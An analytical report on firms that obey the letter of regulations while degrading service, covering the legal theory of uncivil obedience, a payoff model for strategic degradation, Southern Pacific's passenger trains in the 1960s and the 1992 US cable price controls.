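# Complying with regulation while making the product worse: the historical record and AI safety rules

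## How a firm can obey a rule and make its product worse

A firm can do everything the text of a rule requires and still let its product or service get worse. Suppose a law forbids banks from closing their last branch in any town. A bank that had planned to shut forty loss-making branches keeps them all. To staff them, it cuts the opening hours of every branch in the region from five days a week to one morning. The law doesn't cover opening hours, so the bank has complied, but its customers get worse service than before, and some of them will blame the law.

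Firms in railways, cable television, cars and websites have obeyed rules in ways that made their products worse, and legislatures that write safety rules for AI developers have to consider that those developers could do the same. When employees do this, it is called "working to rule" or "malicious compliance". The terms for firms are less settled, and this report mainly uses four.

Letter compliance means doing what the text of a rule requires, whether or not that serves the rule's purpose. The bank's cut to its opening hours complies with the letter of the law, but it would have been a breach if the law had set a minimum number of hours.

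In cost-driven degradation, quality falls because the rule makes it less profitable or harder to supply, and the firm is not trying to change the rule. The bank is an example if it cut its hours only because the same clerks now had to cover more branches. A price ceiling can have a similar effect, since a firm that is not allowed to charge more can spend less on quality. Cost-driven degradation is lawful as long as the rule does not set a standard for quality.

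Strategic degradation occurs when a firm obeys the letter of a rule but chooses to lower quality, at least partly to weaken the rule, escape it or get it repealed. The bank fits here if its managers could have afforded to open three days a week but chose one morning so that complaints about the queues would reach members of parliament. The same hours, chosen for another reason, would be just as legal but would not be strategic degradation.

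Withholding means not offering a product or feature where a rule applies, while offering it elsewhere. The bank withholds if it stops taking customers in the country that passed the law but still takes them in the country next door. Many rules bind only firms that offer the product, so a firm that doesn't offer it there can't breach them. The firm may withhold because of cost, strategy or uncertainty about what the rule requires.

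A bank that locks the door and reports the branch as open, by contrast, is breaking the law and hoping that nobody checks. The difference matters to the people who run the firm. *Havens for Corporate Lawbreaking* (Moon, 2026) points out that even the fiercest defenders of the profit motive concede that it cannot justify breaking the law, and that under American corporate law, directors who take part in profitable illegality breach their duties to the company. Moon also finds that some jurisdictions are now undermining this obligation. But the obligation covers only illegal acts, so a board that picks the least helpful of several lawful options does not breach it.

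### Obedience as protest

Legal scholars have studied the tactic mainly among protesters. Bulman-Pozen and Pozen, in *Uncivil Obedience* (2015), start from civil disobedience, in which a protester openly breaks a law in order to get a law or policy changed. They then describe its mirror image, protest by following the law in a way that nobody expects. An act is uncivil obedience, on their definition, if it has five features:

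- Conscientiousness: the act is deliberate and rests on a sincere belief about right and wrong.
- Communicativeness: it conveys criticism of a law or policy.
- Reformist intent: a significant purpose of the act is to change or disrupt that law or policy.
- Legality: the actor reasonably and genuinely believes that the act breaks no law.
- Legal provocation: the act draws attention to its own legality while departing from what people expect of someone who follows the law.

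Bulman-Pozen and Pozen's leading example is a protest on a Sunday in April 1993, when about a dozen sports-car enthusiasts drove some 30 miles of the San Diego Freeway at the federal limit of 55 miles an hour, which other drivers there routinely ignored. The Los Angeles Times, in *Slowpokes Make Point at 55 M.P.H.* (1993), reported that motorists on at least 24 other highways did the same that day. The organiser, the National Motorists Association, wanted Congress to let the states set speed limits again. Other drivers tailgated the convoy and shook their fists at it, and one drove onto the shoulder to get past. A spokesman for the California Highway Patrol, whom Bulman-Pozen and Pozen quote, admitted that "there's not much we can do to them". Congress repealed the national limit in 1995, after the price of crude oil had fallen, and neither account credits the protest.

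The drivers obeyed the law they opposed, which Bulman-Pozen and Pozen call the direct form of the tactic. In the more common, indirect form, people follow one set of rules to oppose a different policy. After contract talks between American Airlines and its pilots failed in 2012, pilots began filing maintenance requests for every small fault, which delayed passengers. The requests were technically mandatory, but the pilots had previously skipped many of them so that flights could leave on time.

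People using the two forms have different incentives to be candid about their aims. A driver who wants the speed limit repealed loses nothing by saying so. Someone who exploits one rule to challenge another may prefer to deny it, because admitting it can anger critics and prompt the authorities to rewrite the rule that made the tactic possible. For Bulman-Pozen and Pozen, an act can still count as uncivil obedience when the actor claims to be thinking only of safety, if observers generally understand it as an effort to disrupt a policy.

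### Rules, standards and abuse of right

The protest worked because the 55 mph speed limit was a rule in the narrow legal sense, a directive that ties a fixed response to a fixed fact. "Drive at a reasonable speed" would be a standard, which leaves whoever applies it to weigh the circumstances. A driver going 55 obeys the rule however much traffic builds up behind him, but under the standard, a police officer could object that a convoy driving slowly on a fast freeway is not driving reasonably.

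Any precise rule covers some cases that fall outside its purpose and misses others that fall within it. According to Bulman-Pozen and Pozen, the tactic exploits this gap between text and purpose. Lawmakers can narrow the gap by replacing the rule with a standard. Employees told to work in a "timely and efficient manner", for example, have little chance of working to rule. Lawmakers can also keep the rule and add a standard behind it, so that motorists who hold up a toll plaza by paying in pennies risk a charge of disorderly conduct. Judges can narrow the gap too, by reading a rule in light of its purpose. An American couple, the Boyters, divorced every December and remarried every January to avoid a tax penalty on marriage, until a federal appeals court suggested that the divorces might be shams for tax purposes.

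Lawmakers can instead write an even more precise rule. In the United Kingdom, bronze coins are legal tender only for sums up to 20 pence, so a protester cannot force the tax office to accept £200 of them as payment for a tax bill.

These remedies have drawbacks. Standards give officials more discretion and make the law harder to predict. When officials issue guidance to restore predictability, the standard becomes a rule, and firms can again obey it while defeating its purpose. Narrower rules catch innocent people, such as the child with a piggy bank at the sweet shop. In the banking example, the legislature could require "reasonable" opening hours and then litigate for years over what they are, or it could require thirty hours a week and find that the branch is open for thirty hours but has no cash.

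Continental private law, which governs dealings between private parties, has a more general remedy. Under the doctrine of abuse of right, a court can treat conduct as unlawful even though it stays within the terms of the law. The narrow versions depend on motive. The German Civil Code's provision applies only where the purpose of exercising a right "can only be to cause damage to another", and the textbook case is a landowner who puts up a tall fence solely to deprive a neighbour of light. Under a somewhat wider version, courts ask whether the owner had any legitimate interest, and condemn a landowner who pumps away the groundwater that feeds a neighbour's mill and then wastes it. Under the broadest versions, courts ask whether the conduct fits the normal function of the right or its social and economic purpose. Under a Dutch provision, they weigh the owner's interest against the harm.

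English law took the opposite course. In *Mayor of Bradford v Pickles* (1895), Lord Halsbury held that a person has a right to do a lawful act "however ill the motive might be". Courts in common-law countries still reach some of the same results through other rules, including the duty of good faith in contracts, the law of nuisance and the requirement in tax law that a transaction have a business purpose.

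The narrow doctrine would not apply to the bank, because cutting its hours also saves wages, so harming customers is never its only purpose. A broad version might apply, but Bulman-Pozen and Pozen find that even in Europe the doctrine has remained marginal in public law, which includes most regulation of firms. Some legislation contains its own substitute, such as the ban on circumvention in the European Union's Digital Markets Act.

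### Can obeying the law be a wrong?

Markovits (2016), in *Civility, Rule-Following, and the Authority of Law*, replies that the category of uncivil obedience is nearly empty. He divides the examples by the source of the rules' authority. The state imposes its laws on citizens whether or not they consent, and it claims authority over almost every part of their lives. He argues that such power is legitimate only if the state demands no more than its laws intelligibly require. A further duty to respect custom, or to consider officials' convenience, would have no clear limit. A driver who keeps to a 55 mph speed limit, or a defendant who insists on a trial instead of accepting a plea bargain, therefore gives the law all the respect it is owed and does nothing uncivil.

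Contracts differ from state law because the parties choose them and each contract governs only a small part of life. No contract can foresee every contingency, so each side owes the other good faith in filling the gaps. Employees who work to rule without provocation, only to extract what they could not get when they signed, violate that duty and so breach the contract. On this account "uncivil obedience" is an oxymoron, because obeying the state is never uncivil and incivility towards a contracting partner breaches the contract. Markovits allows two exceptions, American federalism and the private law of civil-law countries, because each mixes imposed authority with consent.

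Correa (2016), in *Civil Dissent by Obedience and Disobedience*, also rejects the new category but classifies the practice differently, as a form of civil disobedience. He argues that a protester who defies social expectations exposes the same gap between law and expectation as one who breaks a rule.

According to the Los Angeles Times, the 1993 convoy began as a phalanx spread across three lanes, with only the fast lane open. Markovits assumes that the drivers did not form a phalanx that might block emergency vehicles, and that they obeyed every other traffic law. The phalanx broke up because the protesters left one car length for every ten miles an hour of speed, as the law required, and faster drivers kept cutting into the spaces.

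Markovits's argument applies imperfectly to a regulated firm. It implies that a bank may choose its opening hours if the text leaves them to the bank, and that the legislature's remedy is to write a better text. But Markovits bases the limit on state power on the freedom and dignity of the persons subject to it, and a corporation has a weaker claim to either than a motorist does. Many regulated firms also hold a licence or franchise that they applied for, and this arrangement looks partly like a bargain, with room for a duty of good faith. Markovits objects to a general duty of civility on top of the law, but he does not insist that courts read statutes literally. A court that interprets the law by its purpose imposes no such duty.

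### Whether a profit-seeking firm fits the concept

Bulman-Pozen and Pozen require a normative motive and exclude "narrowly commercial or competitive behaviors". They say the concept generally excludes most clever tax avoidance, as well as lawsuits that a plaintiff brings to silence critics with legal costs. A bank that wants the branch law gone because branches lose money also falls outside it.

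This standard is easy to meet, however. They expect most work-to-rule campaigns to mix self-interest with a broader complaint about how employers treat workers, and they accept such campaigns as long as the broader complaint has substantial influence. A firm could qualify on the same terms if its managers sincerely believe that a rule harms the public, even if they would also profit from its repeal. Outsiders will seldom be able to tell whether the managers are sincere, because a firm that opposes a rule has a strong incentive to say that the rule is bad for customers, whatever its managers believe.

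Research on corporate disobedience, summarised by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, suggests questions that can be answered without knowing anyone's private thoughts. They include whether the firm is seeking to change the law or merely reacting to enforcement, whether it acts openly or in secret, and whether it operates for profit. The research covers firms that break or defy the law, but the questions about aim and openness apply equally well to firms that obey it.

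Strategic degradation is therefore a looser concept than uncivil obedience. Both must be legal and aimed at the rule, though a firm engaged in strategic degradation may aim only to escape the rule's effect. The firm need not act from conscience, and its conduct need not be communicative or provocative, because it may do better if nobody realises that it had a choice.

### When strategic degradation pays

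A firm with no convictions about the rule would look at the payoff. The following condition is an illustration with invented figures. Strategic degradation pays when

ΔP × V > L + E

where ΔP is the rise in the chance of repeal that the degradation brings about, V is the value of repeal to the firm, L is the profit that the firm loses on a worse product, and E is the penalties that it expects. E can exceed zero even for a firm that complies to the letter, since a court may later read the rule by its purpose.

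If V is $2 billion, ΔP is 5 percentage points, L is $60 million and E is $20 million, the firm expects to gain 0.05 × $2 billion, or $100 million, at a cost of $80 million, for a net gain of $20 million. If customers can switch to a competitor and L rises to $150 million, the cost becomes $170 million and the same conduct loses the firm $70 million. To break even, the firm would then need to raise the chance of repeal by 8.5 points, up from 4. Competition can therefore deter strategic degradation without any change in the rule or its penalties.

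V includes only the value of repeal to the firm that bears L. If every bank would gain from repeal of the branch law, each would prefer that some other bank annoy its customers to get the law repealed. The tactic therefore suits a monopolist, or an industry whose members act together, better than a single firm among many.

L can also be negative, because shorter hours save wages. If the savings exceed the lost business and expected penalties combined, the bank will engage in cost-driven degradation, cutting its hours even when ΔP is zero. If the managers also hope for repeal, both motives lead to the same hours, and an observer who sees only the hours cannot tell them apart.

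ΔP is the hardest term for the firm to control because it depends on whether users blame the rule or the firm for a worse product (blame attribution). If they blame the rule, their experience under it can cause backlash, meaning public or political opposition to the rule. If they blame the firm, legislators may defend or tighten the rule, and ΔP can become negative.

A second set of invented figures shows how much turns on this. Suppose that degradation raises the chance of repeal by 10 points if users blame the rule and lowers it by 5 points if they blame the firm. Write b for the probability that they blame the rule. Then, in percentage points,

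ΔP = 10b − 5(1 − b) = 15b − 5

If the cost is $80 million, ΔP must exceed 4 points, so b must exceed 0.6. If the cost is $170 million, ΔP must exceed 8.5 points, so b must exceed 0.9. A firm whose customers can leave has to be almost certain that they will blame the government.

The drivers of 1993 tried to raise b with bumper stickers and signs that called for repeal. Jim Baxter, the president of the National Motorists Association, told the Los Angeles Times that the signs let people know what the protesters were doing, and that without them he would have expected many rude gestures. Many other drivers passed too fast to read the signs. The protesters had an advantage that few firms share, because the law did not allow them to drive any faster. The bank, by contrast, could lawfully open for longer, and customers who find that out have good reason to blame it.

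### Evidence of motive

The same conduct can result from cost, caution or strategy, so a finding of strategic degradation needs evidence about why the firm acted. Five kinds of evidence can help, each to the extent that it would be unlikely if cost or caution fully explained the conduct.

1. *Internal documents or statements.* A memorandum that connects the shorter hours with the campaign for repeal is the most direct evidence available. It is also scarce, because people who use a rule against its purpose have good reason to keep quiet about it, so the absence of such a document proves little. One manager's angry email does not establish why the firm acted, either.

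2. *A less harmful compliant option that was available.* If the bank could have opened three days a week at the same cost, cost does not explain the single morning. The option has to have been available at the time, and clearly lawful. A firm that passed it over on cautious legal advice may have been wrong without being strategic.

3. *What rivals did under the same rule.* Rivals with similar costs that kept their quality up weaken the claim that the rule left no choice. If every firm's quality fell together, the rule may really be expensive to follow, or the firms may have moved in concert.

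4. *Whether quality returned when the rule changed.* This is weaker evidence than it seems, since quality should recover after repeal whether the firm had been saving money or campaigning. A recovery mostly counts against the possibility that quality was declining for unrelated reasons. It tells more about motive if quality recovers while the cost of compliance stays the same, for instance once repeal is off the table.

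5. *Whether the firm publicised the harm.* A firm that only wants to save money usually has little reason to advertise a worse service. A poster in the branch window that blames parliament for the queue suggests that the bank has voters in mind as well as customers. Honest firms explain unwelcome changes too, so the content of the explanation matters: a claim that the law "forces" the bank to open one morning a week is informative when the law does no such thing and the bank knows it.

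## American passenger trains, 1958 to 1971

American railways were subject to a rule much like the imaginary bank's branch law. A railway generally needed a regulator's permission to drop a passenger train, and until then it had to keep the train running, even at a loss. Throughout the 1960s, there was a dispute over whether federal law also governed the quality of the train, such as its speed or its dining car.

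Before 1958 the states decided these cases. The railways told Congress that state commissions, by refusing applications or simply not acting on them, kept alive trains that the public no longer used. Congress responded in 1958 by adding section 13a to the Interstate Commerce Act, which let a railway go over the states' heads to the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the federal railway regulator. For a train that crossed a state line, the procedure had four steps:

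1. The railway filed a notice with the ICC at least 30 days ahead, sent copies to the governors and posted it in the stations.
2. If the ICC did nothing, the train stopped when the notice ran out, whatever state law required.
3. If the ICC opened an investigation, it could make the railway run the train for up to four more months while it decided.
4. If it found that the public needed the train, and that running it would not unduly burden interstate commerce, it could order the railway to continue for up to a year. After that the railway could file again.

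The notice was optional, but a railway that didn't file it remained subject to state law. For a train that ran within one state, the railway had to ask the state first, and could petition the ICC if the state refused or took longer than 120 days.

Southern Pacific, which ran trains from Oregon to Louisiana, used the procedure for interstate trains to end trains 19 and 20, which ran about 715 miles between Oakland and Portland. It gave notice on 9 November 1964 that the trains would stop on 10 December (Interstate Commerce Commission, 1965), and the ICC gave its approval in March 1965.

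The ICC supplied ten years of totals for the record of the Senate Committee on Commerce's *Study of Essential Railroad Passenger Service* (1968):

| Fiscal years 1959 to 1968 | Interstate | Intrastate |
|---|---|---|
| Notices or petitions filed | 274 | 52 |
| Trains discontinued | 599 | 328 |
| Trains required to continue | 397 | 38 |
| Trains in cases dismissed or withdrawn | 246 | 83 |

Southern Pacific's president, B. F. Biaggini, cited the ICC's refusals to let railways drop trains as proof that the law had not permitted "wholesale abandonment". He had a point, but the ICC saved 250 of its 397 interstate trains in 1966. In the other nine years, railways dropped 503 interstate trains and the ICC kept 147. Refusals were also temporary. The ICC twice ordered Western Pacific to keep running the California Zephyr, its last passenger train, and in July 1969, according to *City of Chicago v.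 United States*, the railway again gave notice that it planned to end the service.

### How poor service could build a case

The ICC weighed public need against the railway's loss, and the quality of service affected both. Suppose, with invented figures, that a train earns $1 million a year and costs $1.1 million to run. The railway removes the dining and sleeping cars, which saves $150,000 a year, but passengers who want a meal or a bed go elsewhere, and revenue falls by $300,000. The annual loss grows from $100,000 to $250,000, and fewer people can testify that they need the train. If the ICC lets the railway discontinue the train after a year, the railway has lost an extra $150,000 but no longer loses the original $100,000 a year. It recovers the extra loss two and a half years after removing the cars.

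A service cut increases a train's recorded loss only if it reduces revenue by more than it saves in costs. Removing a diner that nobody uses would shrink the recorded loss and weaken the railway's case for discontinuing the train.

The tactic also doesn't depend on whom the passengers blame. A firm that hopes for repeal needs voters to be angry at the rule, whereas a railway under section 13a needed only low ridership.

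How regulators measured losses also made a difference. If they had counted a railway's freight profits against a train's losses, a few hundred thousand dollars of lost fares would rarely have mattered. A lower federal court required something close to this when it stopped a railway from ending the last two passenger trains between two North Carolina cities, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1964.

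Accounting choices could also increase a reported loss. The Chicago & North Western reported an intercity passenger deficit of $4.8 million for 1967, which included part of the cost of things that passenger and freight trains both used, such as track. Its direct loss from running the passenger trains was just under $2 million.

### The Sunset Limited

The most heated dispute was over Southern Pacific's Sunset Limited, which ran between New Orleans and Los Angeles. The railway had launched the train in 1894 and bought five new sets of cars for it in 1950. Trains magazine considered the re-equipped train a worthy rival to the Santa Fe's Super Chief.

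On 14 April 1964 Southern Pacific told the California Public Utilities Commission that it planned to put the Sunset and a second train, the Golden State, on nearly the same timetable. The commission replied that such a large change needed a public hearing. Five days later the railway instead combined the two trains between Los Angeles and El Paso, without notifying either the state or the ICC. The commission's November 1967 decision, *Unauthorized Discontinuance of Service by Southern Pacific Company*, reconstructs what followed.

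The railway started a separate train for passengers travelling within California, running from Los Angeles to Niland, in the desert, on the timetable it had just abandoned. Fewer than eight people rode it on an average trip. The railway told a federal court that the train was losing $1,200 a day, and the court barred the state from making the railway run it past the end of May. An appeals court later threw out that order because the judge had not found the irreparable injury that such an order requires. By then the train had long since stopped running, and the railway's own figures to the commission showed a loss of about $910 a day.

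The commission considered the Niland train "so obviously foredoomed from the outset" that it could only be a "diversionary device" to escape regulation. It reasoned that passengers traveling within California had previously ridden trains that were crossing the state anyway, sharing the cost with people going to Texas, while eight tickets had to cover the new train's whole cost.

On the consolidation itself the evidence is less one-sided. For 1966, Southern Pacific estimated these results between Los Angeles and El Paso:

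| | Two separate trains | One combined train |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $7,084,100 | $5,625,700 |
| Expenses | $10,052,400 | $7,820,800 |
| Loss | $2,968,300 | $2,195,100 |

The railway claimed a saving of about $773,000 a year. The commission removed interest charges, allowed for the tax that the losses saved the company elsewhere, and arrived at $357,050. Most of that reduction comes from the tax adjustment, which would halve almost any business saving, so it does not show that the railway had inflated its costs. A further sum of almost $300,000 in shared expenses is more damaging to the railway's claim, because those expenses may simply have moved to other parts of its books.

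Even by the commission's figures, combining the two trains reduced the total loss, as one would expect if the railway was degrading service to save money. But the loss per train rose, from about $1.5 million for each of the original trains to $2.2 million for the one that remained. If the railway later asked to drop the remaining train, it would have a stronger case than it had had for either of the originals.

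The same exhibits implied that consolidation had reduced passenger traffic by 21 per cent. The commission also noted that the railway had scheduled 730 trains a year between Los Angeles and El Paso before consolidation, but ran 555 in 1965 and an estimated 464 in 1966. The first drop is little evidence of lower demand, since the railway had just halved its timetable. The second is better evidence, because it came from a fall in the number of extra trains for busy days. The commission concluded that the railway's "own actions" had turned away a substantial part of its public.

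It also found that Southern Pacific had broken the state's utilities code and its rules on notice. It imposed no penalty and dismissed the case, because nobody had given evidence on how much service Californians now needed. The decision came three and a half years after the trains were combined.

The 1964 consolidation was found illegal, so it does not count as complying with the letter of the rules. The railway had gambled that the state's rules did not apply, and it was not penalized when it lost that argument. It may have thought the odds were good. Another decision, California Public Utilities Commission (1966), examined whether the railway had wrongfully merged two trains on its line to Ogden, Utah, and in that case the railway argued that no reduction had taken place.

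### The automat car and case 34733

In 1966 Southern Pacific replaced the Sunset's dining car with an automat car, where passengers bought food from machines. Trains calls the change "hugely symbolic and unusually cynical" and says that widespread condemnation did nothing to deter Biaggini. Unlike the consolidation, the automat car did not remove a train from the timetable, so it did not require a discontinuance case. Anyone who objected had to show that a regulator had the authority to set standards for onboard service.

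In ICC case 34733, hearing examiner John S. Messer took evidence on Southern Pacific's service between California and Louisiana. He issued his report and recommended order in *Adequacy of Railroad Passenger Service* on 22 April 1968 (Messer, 1968). The railway unions put a passage from it into the record of the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce's *Railroad Passenger Train Service* (1968). Witnesses had testified that the railway "systematically downgraded" its trains. They described longer running times, dirty equipment, broken connections and the loss of sleeping, lounge and dining cars. Some had struggled to book sleeping space, then found it empty when they boarded. They said many former passengers now travelled by other means, in some cases on other railways. The witnesses praised the train crews but not the station staff.

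This passage is Messer's summary of testimony, not a finding about motive, and the unions that circulated it had jobs at stake. Still, the detail about sleeping space is hard to explain as cost-cutting, because a railway saves money by removing a sleeping car, not by hauling it with unsold beds.

The full ICC scheduled argument for 18 September 1968 on the merits of the case and on two general questions: whether it had jurisdiction over passenger service and, if so, whether it should set minimum standards. Meanwhile it asked Congress for express power to attach service conditions when it ordered a railway to keep the last train on a route, which suggests it was somewhat unsure of its existing powers. Anthony Haswell, head of the National Association of Railroad Passengers, supported the bill but thought the ICC had never fully used the authority it already had. The president of the Louisville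 & Nashville called service conditions "a tremendous invasion of the responsibilities of management".

On 24 May 1968, a month after Messer's report, Southern Pacific applied to discontinue the Sunset. According to *A Redemption, of Sorts* (2011), an enthusiast's history from Streamliner Schedules, the ICC accused the railway of deliberately discouraging passengers and told it to keep the train and restore beds and meals. The railway replied that the ICC could not dictate levels of service. After more than a year of stalemate, the two sides compromised. From 1 October 1970 the Sunset had sleeping cars and proper food again, but ran three days a week instead of daily.

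Streamliner Schedules does not record how the ICC answered the general question of its power over service. Congress still considered the matter open. In November 1969 a House committee held eight days of hearings on passenger-train bills, and the U.S. House of Representatives (1969) lists service standards among their subjects.

### Cars, aircraft and the mail

The railways argued that trains were empty because people had bought cars and taken to flying, and that managers were cutting a service its customers had already left. Howard Hosmer, an ICC examiner, made much the same argument in a 1958 report on the passenger deficit, and so did the economist George Hilton, a witness at both congressional hearings in 1968. The Department of Transportation told the Senate committee that the ICC's 1959 inquiry and the Senate's own Doyle Report of 1961 had both concluded that, by any usual test, the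 need for intercity passenger trains had largely disappeared.

The best support comes from railways that kept their standards up. William Moloney, general counsel of the Association of American Railroads, told the senators that the Santa Fe spent about $1 million a year on passenger advertising and ran excellent trains between Chicago and Los Angeles. Its passenger traffic fell by 17.3 per cent in 1967 and by a further 25 per cent in early 1968. The Broadway Limited between New York and Chicago declined despite better equipment, better service and an advertising campaign. It filled up when a strike grounded five major airlines, and emptied again when the strike ended. Moloney was lobbying against the bill and chose his examples accordingly, but a train that fills only when airlines are grounded is losing passengers to air travel, and better service won't bring them back.

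Railroads also lost mail revenue. Many trains carried few passengers and depended on mail contracts, which the Post Office cancelled in large numbers in the late 1960s. The Norfolk & Western lost $615,000 a year on one principal train when the Post Office withdrew the train's first-class and preferential mail. Seaboard Coast Line dropped five pairs of trains in about six months, and its president wrote that lost mail revenue was almost the only reason. The same company said that its Florida trains were well patronised and that it did not intend to drop the main ones. California Public Utilities Commission (1964) had already dealt with Santa Fe trains that depended on mail, though it also complained that the 1958 Act appeared to encourage abandonment.

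The deficits were large even if the accounting was generous. Penn Central reported a deficit of $85 million for 1967. Southern Pacific reported nearly $20 million, which Biaggini put at 27 per cent of its freight earnings. As long as railroads had to run passenger trains without a subsidy, their shareholders or freight customers bore the losses.

Critics of section 13a looked instead at places like Memphis, which once had passenger routes in ten directions and was left with a single north-south line after the section's first ten years. Fogarty introduced a bill to repeal the section after events in his Rhode Island district (Fogarty 1963, *Saving Railroad Passenger Service*). Samuel Friedel, who chaired the House hearing, accused the ICC of letting railways "flout what authority the Commission had". The backlash was directed at the railways, the ICC and the law that let them discontinue trains,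 and hardly at all at the duty to run them, so public anger would not have gotten that duty repealed.

### Cost or strategy

Railways wanted to stop running passenger trains because they had lost traffic, but some may also have deliberately made service worse to drive the remaining passengers away. The five kinds of evidence set out earlier conflict on whether Southern Pacific did this.

The California decision cites no company document that connects poor service with a plan to drop the Sunset. Southern Pacific said openly that it wanted to leave the passenger business, but it said nothing in public about deliberately making the service worse. Biaggini wrote in July 1968 that the travelling public had "in most instances abandoned" the trains, although his company's exhibits implied that one route had lost about a fifth of its passenger traffic because of the company's consolidation.

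Southern Pacific had less harmful options. California's rules allowed a railway in urgent need to cut a service before the hearing, but Southern Pacific never asked to do this. It also had the sleeping cars in storage, and it put them back into use once it had its compromise. Their return is weaker evidence of the railway's motives than it may seem, because by then the railway was running three trains a week instead of seven. A company worried only about money might well have agreed to restore the cars in exchange for running fewer trains.

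The comparison with other railways supports both sides. Western Pacific said that it had tried everything "short of downgrading" the California Zephyr, but its loss on the train rose from over $500,000 in 1966 to over $1.2 million in 1967. Good service did not save this long-distance train, though the example also shows that poor service was a choice. Southern Pacific had a commercial reason to make that choice, so there need not have been a plot. If a train is going to lose money whatever happens, serving the cheapest food that meets the legal requirement is an obvious way to save money.

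The most suspicious cases are the unsold beds and the Niland train, which the railway designed so that it was certain to fail. Cost is enough to explain the automat car and the consolidation, though the prospect of an easier discontinuance case must have made both more attractive. Even this mixed verdict cannot soundly be extended to the whole industry, because many of the trains that disappeared had already lost their mail and most of their riders.

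Tighter rules could also have made service worse. Ben Heineman, the chairman of the Chicago & North Western, warned the Senate committee that if Congress protected the last train on each route, railways would try to discontinue other trains, including busier ones. He said his own company might seek cuts on its line from Chicago to Milwaukee and Green Bay, where six to ten trains ran daily. Instead of that protection, he asked for a subsidy of 90 per cent of what a railway would save by discontinuing a train. His warning was partly a threat, but it was credible because the existing law would have let him try to make those cuts.

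### The transfer to Amtrak

Congress ended the argument by transferring the losses to a national passenger corporation, first called Railpax and then Amtrak, which took over most intercity trains on 1 May 1971. Railpax (1971) announced routes between 21 pairs of cities that March, under instructions to eliminate uneconomic and duplicate services. The first criterion on its list was current ridership and the number of trains a week, so a route that had declined started at a disadvantage even if its owner had let it run down.

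Regulation covered the quality of service only after Amtrak took over from the railroads. The Interstate Commerce Commission (1978) reported to Congress on the regulations for the adequacy of Amtrak's service, and on the complaints, inspections and enforcement cases under them. The Sunset Limited was among the trains Amtrak kept, and forty years later it was still running three days a week.

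## Price controls on cable television and telephones

Rate regulation, or public control of the prices a firm may charge, can leave a gap like the one in the railway laws, because the regulator fixes the price of a service while the firm still decides how good it is. The United States lifted price controls on cable television in 1984, restored them in 1992 and began to relax them in 1994. Most states also changed how they controlled telephone prices during the 1990s. These changes let economists compare the same service under different rules, and their results are more mixed than the theory suggests.

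### Why a price ceiling can lower quality

The economist Michael Spence set out the problem in 1975. Take a firm with no competitors that sells at a price p. Each unit costs c(s) to supply, where s is its quality, and buyers take D(p, s) units. Once a regulator has set p, the firm chooses the quality that maximises its profit:

(p − c(s)) × D(p, s)

It keeps improving the product until

(p − c(s)) × D_s = c′(s) × D

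Here D_s is the number of extra units the firm sells after a small improvement in quality, and c′(s) is what the improvement adds to the cost of each unit. The left side is the profit on the new sales, and the right side is the extra cost across all sales. A lower price shrinks the margin, p − c(s), so the firm earns less from each customer attracted by better quality. Weisman (2002), in *Price Regulation and Quality*, derives a similar result for a firm that invests in quality without knowing exactly what quality will result. Lowering the price cap reduces the investment, as long as some secondary effects on costs and demand are small.

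Suppose, with invented figures, that demand is D = 20 − p + 4s and unit cost is c = s², where p is price and s is quality. A firm that can set both price and quality maximizes profit by charging 16 and choosing a quality of 2. If a regulator caps the price at 10, the profit-maximizing quality satisfies 4(10 − s²) = 2s(10 + 4s), and quality drops to about 1.17.

| | No cap | Cap of 10 | Cap of 8 |
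|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 | 1.17 | 0.91 |
| Sales | 12 | 14.7 | 15.7 |
| Firm's profit | 144 | 127 | 112 |
| Consumer surplus | 72 | 108 | 123 |

Consumer surplus is the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they pay, and with this demand curve it equals D²/2. A cap of 10 cuts quality by about two fifths, yet buyers are better off. A fall in quality after a price cap therefore doesn't prove that the cap hurt them. If the firm had kept quality at 2, however, consumer surplus would have risen to 162, so the cut in quality eliminates three fifths of the possible gain. The firm cuts quality because its profit would otherwise be only 108.

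A cap can also leave buyers worse off. If the demand curve has a 2 in place of the 20, hardly anyone wants the product unless it is good. Without a cap, the firm then charges 7 for a quality of 2, and consumer surplus is 4.5. A cap of 2 lowers quality to 0.82 but raises the surplus to 5.3. A cap of 0.5 lowers quality to 0.30 and the surplus to 3.7, which is less than without a cap. Crawford (2014), in *Cable Regulation in the Internet Era*, reports a similar pattern from theoretical work by Besanko, Donnenfeld and White, in which a small price reduction can help consumers but a cap that is too low can hurt both them and the firm.

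In both examples, buyers gain if and only if sales rise. Economists can therefore judge a price cap by its effect on sales, without measuring quality directly, because customers who get a better deal overall should buy more.

How much quality falls also depends on how easily the firm can change it. Hazlett, in *Rate Regulation and the Quality of Cable Television*, compares cable with rented housing. A landlord under rent control can neglect repairs, but the building already exists and decays slowly. A cable company can replace a channel at little cost. If changing the product cost nothing, a firm that had to sell at 90 per cent of its old price would sell a package 10 per cent smaller, and the cap would have no effect. Regulators usually try to prevent this by setting quality standards too, but they could do little about cable, because American courts treat cable operators as publishers and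 the First Amendment protects their choice of channels.

### The 1992 Cable Act

In the early 1990s, nearly every American household that wanted cable could buy it from only one company. The Cable Act of 1984 had ended price controls for 97 per cent of systems. *The impact of the 1992 Cable Act on household demand and welfare* (Crawford, 2000) reports that prices rose by 56 per cent between November 1986 and April 1991, or by 24 per cent after inflation. The most popular package also grew from 27 to 35 channels, so the inflation-adjusted price per channel rose by only about 5 per cent. Congress gave more weight to the rise in subscribers' bills, and in October 1992 it restored price controls over President Bush's veto, the only one of his vetoes that it overrode.

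The Act covered the basic package, which included local broadcast stations, and the larger "expanded basic" packages with channels such as ESPN and CNN. It did not cover channels that customers bought individually, such as HBO. Local authorities could regulate the basic package if the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) certified them, and the FCC itself handled complaints about the larger packages.

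In April 1993 the FCC ordered cable systems that charged more than a benchmark to cut their prices from that September, either to the benchmark or by 10 per cent, whichever cut was smaller. It based the 10 per cent figure on a comparison of monopoly systems with systems that met the Act's definition of effective competition. Hazlett objects that this definition included systems that merely had few subscribers, which charged more than the monopolies did. Where a second cable company had won a real share of the market, prices were about 22 per cent lower, so the cap was mild by the FCC's own measure.

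The FCC applied the cap to the price per channel, which rewarded operators for adding cheap channels. Suppose a system sells 20 channels for $20 and has to lower its price per channel from $1 to 90 cents. The package now costs $18. If the system adds three home-shopping channels, it can charge $20.70 (23 × 90 cents) for a package that most viewers value no more than the old one. The real benchmarks varied with the number of channels, so the gain was seldom this simple, but operators did add such channels. Home-shopping channels pay cable companies to carry them, and 24 per cent of systems added QVC, the largest. C-SPAN, which broadcasts Congress, lost about a million subscribers when the price cuts took effect, because systems dropped it or carried it for only part of the day.

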